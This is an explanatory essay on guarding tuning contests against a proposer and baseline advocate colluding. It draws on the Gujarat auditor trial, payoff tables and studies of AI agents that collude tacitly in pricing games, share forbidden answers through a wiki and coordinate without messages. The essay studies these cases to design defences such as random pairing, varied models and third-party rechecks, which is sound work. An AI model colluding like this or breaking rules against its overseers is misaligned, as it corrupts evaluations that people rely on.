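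Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One advocate's opinion was unknown, another was known to disagree with the assigned argument, and the third was known to believe it. The groups discussed a management problem, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. The advocate known to believe the argument had no such effect, although this person differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been assigned the role.

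Other research has found benefits from assigned critics. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk, cited in De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) review of conflict in teams, found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier studies found devil's advocacy more effective than relying on an expert without any organized disagreement. These findings can be compatible with Nemeth's. An assigned critic may be better than none but worse than a sincere one, and may help a group avoid a bad plan without helping it invent new ones.

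Nemeth and colleagues kept the arguments the same, so their results show how listeners respond, but not whether an assigned critic would look less hard for good arguments. This matters for a tuning contest because the advocate's sincerity can't change the measured margin once the configuration is submitted. A judge who reruns a baseline will get a score of 76 whether the advocate believes in the method or was assigned to defend it.

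A critic's sincerity could still affect how hard they work to find the configuration. Anil cared whether Shampoo looked slow, and a hired advocate might not. Pay can supply some of the missing motivation, as the economic theory of advocates predicts, and the judge can use the score to check whether it has. Similarly, a red team in computer security can prove that it got into the network, whatever it thinks of the company, while a devil's advocate in a meeting has no comparable result to show.

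The advocate again has to persuade a listener when a judge must make a decision that no score can settle. For example, the advocate may say that the baseline's code has a bug and ask permission to fix it. The judge may dismiss a good point because it is the advocate's job to make such arguments. The advocate can reduce this risk by submitting runs with and without the fix, along with evidence that the published algorithm was supposed to work as it does with the fix.

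### What a tuning contest can borrow

The most useful practice to borrow from adversarial collaboration is settling questions of interpretation in advance. Jordan and Anil argued about an undocumented stability option only after Anil had used it. An arbiter could have asked both beforehand whether such options counted as tuning. Each could also have predicted the margin. If a proposer expects a lead of at least five points and the advocate expects less than one, a measured margin of three gives both a reason to reconsider.

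Mellers and colleagues' rule about uncooperative participants would also be valuable. An advocate who withdraws when the baseline is losing, or a proposer who withdraws when the new method's lead disappears, should not be able to prevent publication. The judge should hold both entries and report the margin even if either side withdraws.

Giving each side one more turn is a good idea, but in a tuning contest both sides need to take it at the same time. Kahneman designed his experiment after seeing from Hertwig's results that removing the filler made the effect vanish with "and are". Knowing the other side's results helps everyone in a search for an explanation, but in a tuning contest it would favour whoever moves last, as in the Muon dispute. The judge could show both sides the first-round scores simultaneously, give each the same additional budget and accept their final configurations together.

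Adversarial tuning also needs experts, but they won't always be committed rivals. The M-Competition could recruit people who had built some of the complex methods. For a baseline with no volunteer, such as AdamW, the judge has to make sure that the person or AI agent appointed to tune it knows the method well.

Testing a theory requires its supporters' consent, because only they can commit it to a prediction. If they don't accept the test, they can say that it missed the point. A tuning contest doesn't require such consent, because a baseline's score on a fixed task doesn't depend on what anyone thinks the baseline predicts. The judge can therefore consult both sides about the rules and then overrule them, which avoids the lenient criteria that may result when everyone has to agree.

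The score is the largest difference, but it measures only the submitted configuration, not the whole method. A losing advocate can say that better settings would have won, much as a theorist can keep a theory's core and revise the details. But the advocate's claim is easy to test, because somebody can run the better settings. If several serious attempts fail to find any, the claim becomes less believable.

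It may be best to avoid close contact between the sides. Kahneman and Hertwig had to negotiate phrases, designs and the wording of their joint paper, but neither stood to lose pay if the other did well. Proposers and advocates who negotiate directly could also find out what each would accept in return for an easier contest. A judge can get most of the benefit of negotiation by asking each side for suggestions separately.

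## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the risk that the two sides collude

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so for years plants could buy a lenient audit. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile mill cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently inventing readings. A baseline advocate whom the proposer chooses and pays would have a similar reason to go easy on the proposer.

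### A trial with 473 factories

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

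Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the invented figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. A few very high readings in the comparison group account for part of the effect. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

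The reforms were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on each other. A plant could offset a flat fee with a side payment if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecks would achieve little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work. Separate but weaker evidence for the accuracy bonus comes from auditors' pollution readings under the new system, which had been falling and then jumped when the bonus began.

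The auditors' honesty seems to have mattered less than their incentives. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. This is encouraging for a judge, who would not need unusually principled advocates.

### Choosing, paying and rechecking an advocate

A judge can copy the first two reforms by drawing the advocate at random from a qualified pool and paying them from a fund the proposer doesn't control. The judge's discretion is worth limiting too. Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials like this one. Software makes the draw, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who inspects a plant.

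Rechecking is harder to copy in machine learning. A second measurement of a factory's emissions can expose a false first one. But if an advocate has deliberately left the baseline at 70, rerunning the submitted configuration only confirms that score. To find out whether the baseline could have reached 76, somebody else has to tune it again. The equivalent of the engineering college is therefore a third tuner, who starts from the same defaults and sees neither side's work.

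The judge can't copy the accuracy bonus, because nobody knows the baseline's best score. The judge can instead pay the advocate for a high score, but the advocate could still collude with the proposer.

### The price of a weak baseline

In the earlier example, tuning lifts the baseline from 70 to 76, and the method under test scores 78. Suppose the tuning takes effort worth 1 point to the advocate, and the judge pays the proposer the method's margin over the baseline and the advocate the baseline's gain from tuning.

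| | Proposer | Advocate | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate tunes the baseline | 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 7 |
| Advocate does nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Advocate does nothing and receives 5.5 from the proposer | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8 |

The advocate will accept any side payment above 5, and the proposer will offer anything below 6, so both are better off with a payment in between. Their joint gain is only the saved effort of 1, because the judge's total payment doesn't depend on the baseline's final score *b*:

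(78 − *b*) + (*b* − 70) = 8.

The judge loses much more than the pair gains, since the reported margin is 8 when it should be 2.

Paying the advocate the negative of the margin leaves the incentive to collude unchanged. The advocate gets −2 − 1 = −3 for tuning and −8 for doing nothing, so a bribe must still exceed 5, and the proposer still gains 6 from the weak baseline.

Paying the advocate more per point can prevent this particular deal. At 1.2 for each point gained, tuning earns the advocate 7.2 − 1 = 6.2, which is more than the proposer would pay to prevent it. Smaller deals may survive, however. If the last point costs 0.5 to find, the pair still does better by skipping it, because finding it adds only 0.2 to their combined pay. The higher rate also gives the pair a reason to inflate the baseline. The proposer could leak part of the new method to the advocate, who would earn 1.2 for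 every point it added to the baseline while the proposer lost 1. The judge would therefore have to enforce the ban on copying from the method under test.

### Saving improvements for later

Repeated contests can make collusion far more profitable. Suppose the same pair meets three times, with a method that scores 78 each time, and the judge uses each round's tuned baseline as the next round's starting point. An honest advocate raises the baseline to 76 in the first round, earns 5 after effort, and has nothing left to gain in later rounds. The proposer earns 2 in each round, for a combined 11. If the advocate never tunes, the proposer earns 8 in each round, or 24 in total. Any side payment from the proposer to the advocate between 5 and 18 then benefits both.

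Even without a bribe, an advocate has little reason to release improvements quickly. Releasing two points per round earns the same total as releasing all six at once, and makes the advocate look productive for longer. If the judge reappoints only advocates who keep finding improvements, holding some back is the better strategy. Economists call this the ratchet effect, which also occurs when workers avoid beating a target because the manager will raise it.

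A judge can counter it by continuing to pay for an improvement in later rounds. If the advocate earns the gain over the original 70 in each of three rounds, an honest advocate makes 3 × 6 − 1 = 17 and the proposer makes 6. Their total of 23 is only 1 less than they could make by colluding, the same gap as in a single contest. But the judge then pays for the same six points three times.

Two participants who take turns as proposer and advocate can collude without paying each other. Over two contests, each earns 7 if both always tune (5 as advocate and 2 as proposer), but 8 if neither does (0 as advocate and 8 as proposer). An advocate who breaks this arrangement gains 5 immediately but loses 6 in the next contest, when the other side retaliates by tuning. The arrangement can therefore last if the chance of another contest with the same partner is at least 5/6.

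### AI agents that need no messages

Tuning may be no burden to an AI agent, in which case skimping on it saves no effort for the two sides to share through a bribe in a single contest. A developer who penalizes agents for using too much computing time would restore the incentive to skimp. An agent in training also can't normally give part of its reward to another agent, so trading favours is more plausible than bribery.

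Copies of one model may not need to negotiate the trade. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) summarizes theories of how players coordinate without communicating. They may all choose the option that stands out most, or each may know that the others reason in exactly the same way. A copy that decides to make less effort as advocate could reasonably expect another copy to do the same.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well language models find a common answer. They asked 16 models and about 300 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some had no reason to match anyone, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and others were rewarded for giving a different answer.

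| Pairs giving the same answer | No reason to match | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models, on average | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Most of the agreement between the copies existed before anyone rewarded it. That makes collusion hard to recognize in a tuning contest, since two copies might both neglect the same setting just because they share the same tendencies. Keeping each side's identity secret would probably not help much, because telling models that they faced an exact copy of themselves raised their agreement by only about two percentage points.

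Copies can coordinate on something harmless, such as naming the same city, but *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) found that they can also coordinate in breaking a rule. Copies of a model took a quiz in which each held only some of the answers. The instructions forbade sharing and didn't mention that the other participants were copies. The copies were linked only by a wiki without a search function or list of pages, so one could find another's answer only by guessing the exact title of the page. Averaged across five models, two copies made 17% of the possible forbidden transfers, and 128 copies made 56%.

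The lower figure is more relevant to a contest with one proposer and one advocate. It is still far above zero, even though the agents had no plan and no knowledge of each other. But the quiz gave them an obvious benefit, the missing answer, whereas an advocate who leaves a baseline weak gains nothing unless the other side later returns the favour.

### Lessons from pricing

Economists have let language models set prices to test whether they cooperate at a third party's expense. In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each had instructions to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate. They could see past prices but couldn't send messages. Prices still settled above the competitive level, where neither seller could earn more in a single round by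 changing its price alone. A later version of the study found the same with GPT-5.2.

The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound some simulations, replaced an agent's plans with text about avoiding price wars, and ran the next step again. The agent chose a higher price. An advocate could similarly reason that tuning hard now will provoke the other side to tune hard later.

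Collusion of this kind doesn't require a very capable model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports it in a reasoning model with only 7 billion parameters, and adding noise to the market did not reduce it. So a judge shouldn't expect random variation between training runs to disrupt a tacit arrangement.

Training can make collusion more dependable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote agents' instructions to improve their results. The agents then priced more steadily and coordinated their collusion better, even in markets they had not seen. The improved instructions included avoiding ties and keeping a stable discount relative to the rival.

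A developer who trains a proposer and an advocate together could cause similar collusion by accident. If both agents receive the sum of their rewards, the baseline's final score cancels out, as it did in the equation above, and neither agent has any reason to tune the baseline. With an added penalty for computing time, the pair would receive the most reward when the advocate did nothing. Giving each agent only its own reward avoids this error, though over many rounds the agents might still learn to trade favours.

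The pricing results probably overstate the danger in a single tuning contest. Two sellers who both raise prices both earn more, so they have a large shared gain to discover. Under the payment rules above, a proposer and an advocate have almost opposite interests, and the most they can gain together is the effort they save. The pricing experiments are a better guide to repeated contests, where the shared gain can be large and each side can respond to what the other did last time.

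### Can variety prevent collusion?

In 2022, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that developers can make collusion difficult even among AI systems far more capable than people. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which starts from the question of what would make collusion a losing strategy for a completely selfish AI. His answer is that collusion becomes harder the more the participants differ in knowledge, abilities and roles, especially if they can't communicate freely and one of them could gain by exposing the rest. Developers control many of these conditions, so Drexler objects to treating a group of AI systems as a single actor.

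Critics reply that very capable systems would look for the arrangement that served them all best, and might find one their designers had not imagined. The systems might cooperate without communicating, if each could predict the others' reasoning well enough to know that they would cooperate too. People couldn't join such an arrangement, because they couldn't predict the AIs' reasoning that well. Drexler answered that giving up a promising approach requires an argument close to a proof, and that an appeal to the systems' cleverness is not such an argument.

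Some people who find Drexler persuasive about large, varied groups still expect two very capable players to collude in an open-ended game. A tuning contest does have two players, but it is far from open-ended, because each side only submits a list of settings for the judge to run. These critics also concede that two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, though they doubt that developers can reliably give an AI a chosen goal. Setting the advocate's reward to minus the margin makes the two sides' rewards opposite, apart from effort, but the agents may have other goals. For example, two copies of a model might both prefer that the model's research look successful.

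None of this settles what superintelligent agents would do, but experiments on present systems can show which differences between participants matter. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents in a pricing game like the one above.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language-model agents | 22% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
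| One patient agent and one that wanted quick profits | 10% |
| One agent with less access to the rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning agent | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Q-learning is an older technique in which a program estimates from experience how much reward each action brings. The Q-learning agent apparently couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. When the two models differed in size, it hardly mattered, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. These results support Drexler's emphasis on variety, but only for some kinds.

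### Which remedies are worth using

**Different model families.** Using different models should help, but not as much as one might hope. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, different models that wanted to match still did so 52% of the time, well above the 31% for people. The benefit depends on which models the judge combines. If *p* and *q* are the shares of two models' choices that fall on option *t*, the chance that they choose the same option is

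Σ *p*(*t*) *q*(*t*),

added up over all the options. For page titles in the quiz, Tan and colleagues calculated this chance as 30% for two copies of Qwen3-8B, 64% for two copies of Gemma 3 27B, and only 5% for one of each. A judge could run a similar test on tuning problems before deciding which models to pair. Choosing two sizes of one model would be a poor substitute, given how well the larger and smaller pricing agents cooperated.

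With random pairing in a pool of 20 participants, the chance of drawing the same partner next time is about 5%, far below the 5/6 needed to sustain the exchange of favours. Random pairing also removes the benefit of a reputation for leniency, as it did in Gujarat. The pool needs to be varied, because random pairing achieves much less among 20 copies of one model, where any of the copies may repay a favour.

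Training the two agents separately prevents them from learning a joint strategy and keeps the developer from mistakenly rewarding them for their combined result, but it doesn't remove what they already had in common. The pricing agents in the study by Fish and colleagues kept prices high without any joint training in the game. Developers should still avoid joint training, but they shouldn't treat separately trained copies as independent.

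Collusion is harder when the two sides have no shared channel. In the quiz, the copies could pass on answers only through the wiki, so closing it would have stopped them. In a single contest, the rule that keeps each side's work secret already nearly closes the channel. Repeated contests are harder to seal because the sides can signal through scores. An advocate who learns that the baseline lost by eight points, when it could have lost by only two, may take this as an offer to collude. The pricing agents had no information except prices, and Keppo and colleagues found that hiding some of the price history cut the excess from 22% to 7%. A judge could likewise delay the release of scores or report only averages over many contests, though researchers would then have to wait for usable results.

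Instructions not to collude take almost no effort to add, but their effect varies greatly between models. With 16 copies taking the quiz, the ban on sharing reduced collusion in eight of 14 models, and Gemma 3 27B still colluded in 73% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the ban but did so in 55% of cases without it. Two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, almost never colluded with or without the ban.

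Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with stronger measures. The warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, in proportion to the overcharge, brought prices close to that level. Adding an active third seller had the largest effect. The ranking is preliminary because the experiment used only one inexpensive model. It agrees with what happened in Gujarat, where auditors falsified readings even though they had for years faced a formal threat of losing their licence.

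**Random rechecks by a third tuner.** Rechecks combine both of Garra's stronger measures, since they bring in another participant and reduce the profit from collusion. Suppose the judge has a third tuner retune the baseline in 20% of contests. If this tuner reaches 76, the judge uses that score to calculate the margin but pays the advocate only for the advocate's own work. A colluding proposer then expects

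0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8,

and the advocate earns nothing from the judge. Their combined 6.8 is less than the 7 they would make by competing, so the deal no longer pays, even without a fine.

Rechecking more than one contest in six is enough to deter collusion if the third tuner always finds the improvement, but if the tuner finds it only half the time, the judge has to recheck more than one in three. As in Gujarat, the reforms depend on each other, because rechecks work badly when the starting point moves up each round. In the three-round example, rechecking 20% of contests would still leave the colluding pair with about 17.7, against 11 for honest work. If the judge also kept paying for earlier improvements, honest work would bring in 23 and the pair would no longer gain by colluding.

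Correcting the score is fairer than fining the advocate, because even an honest advocate can miss a good configuration. A single shortfall is weak evidence of collusion, but an advocate who repeatedly falls short against one proposer and not against others deserves closer investigation.

The third tuner must not collude with the other two. In the pricing game, a third patient agent joined in and prices rose to 36% above the competitive level. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people who rechecked Gujarat's auditors might eventually collude with them. Standard search software is a good choice for most rechecks because nobody can bribe it. But it would miss an undocumented option like the one Anil used for Shampoo, so a judge might also send a few randomly chosen contests to a human specialist.
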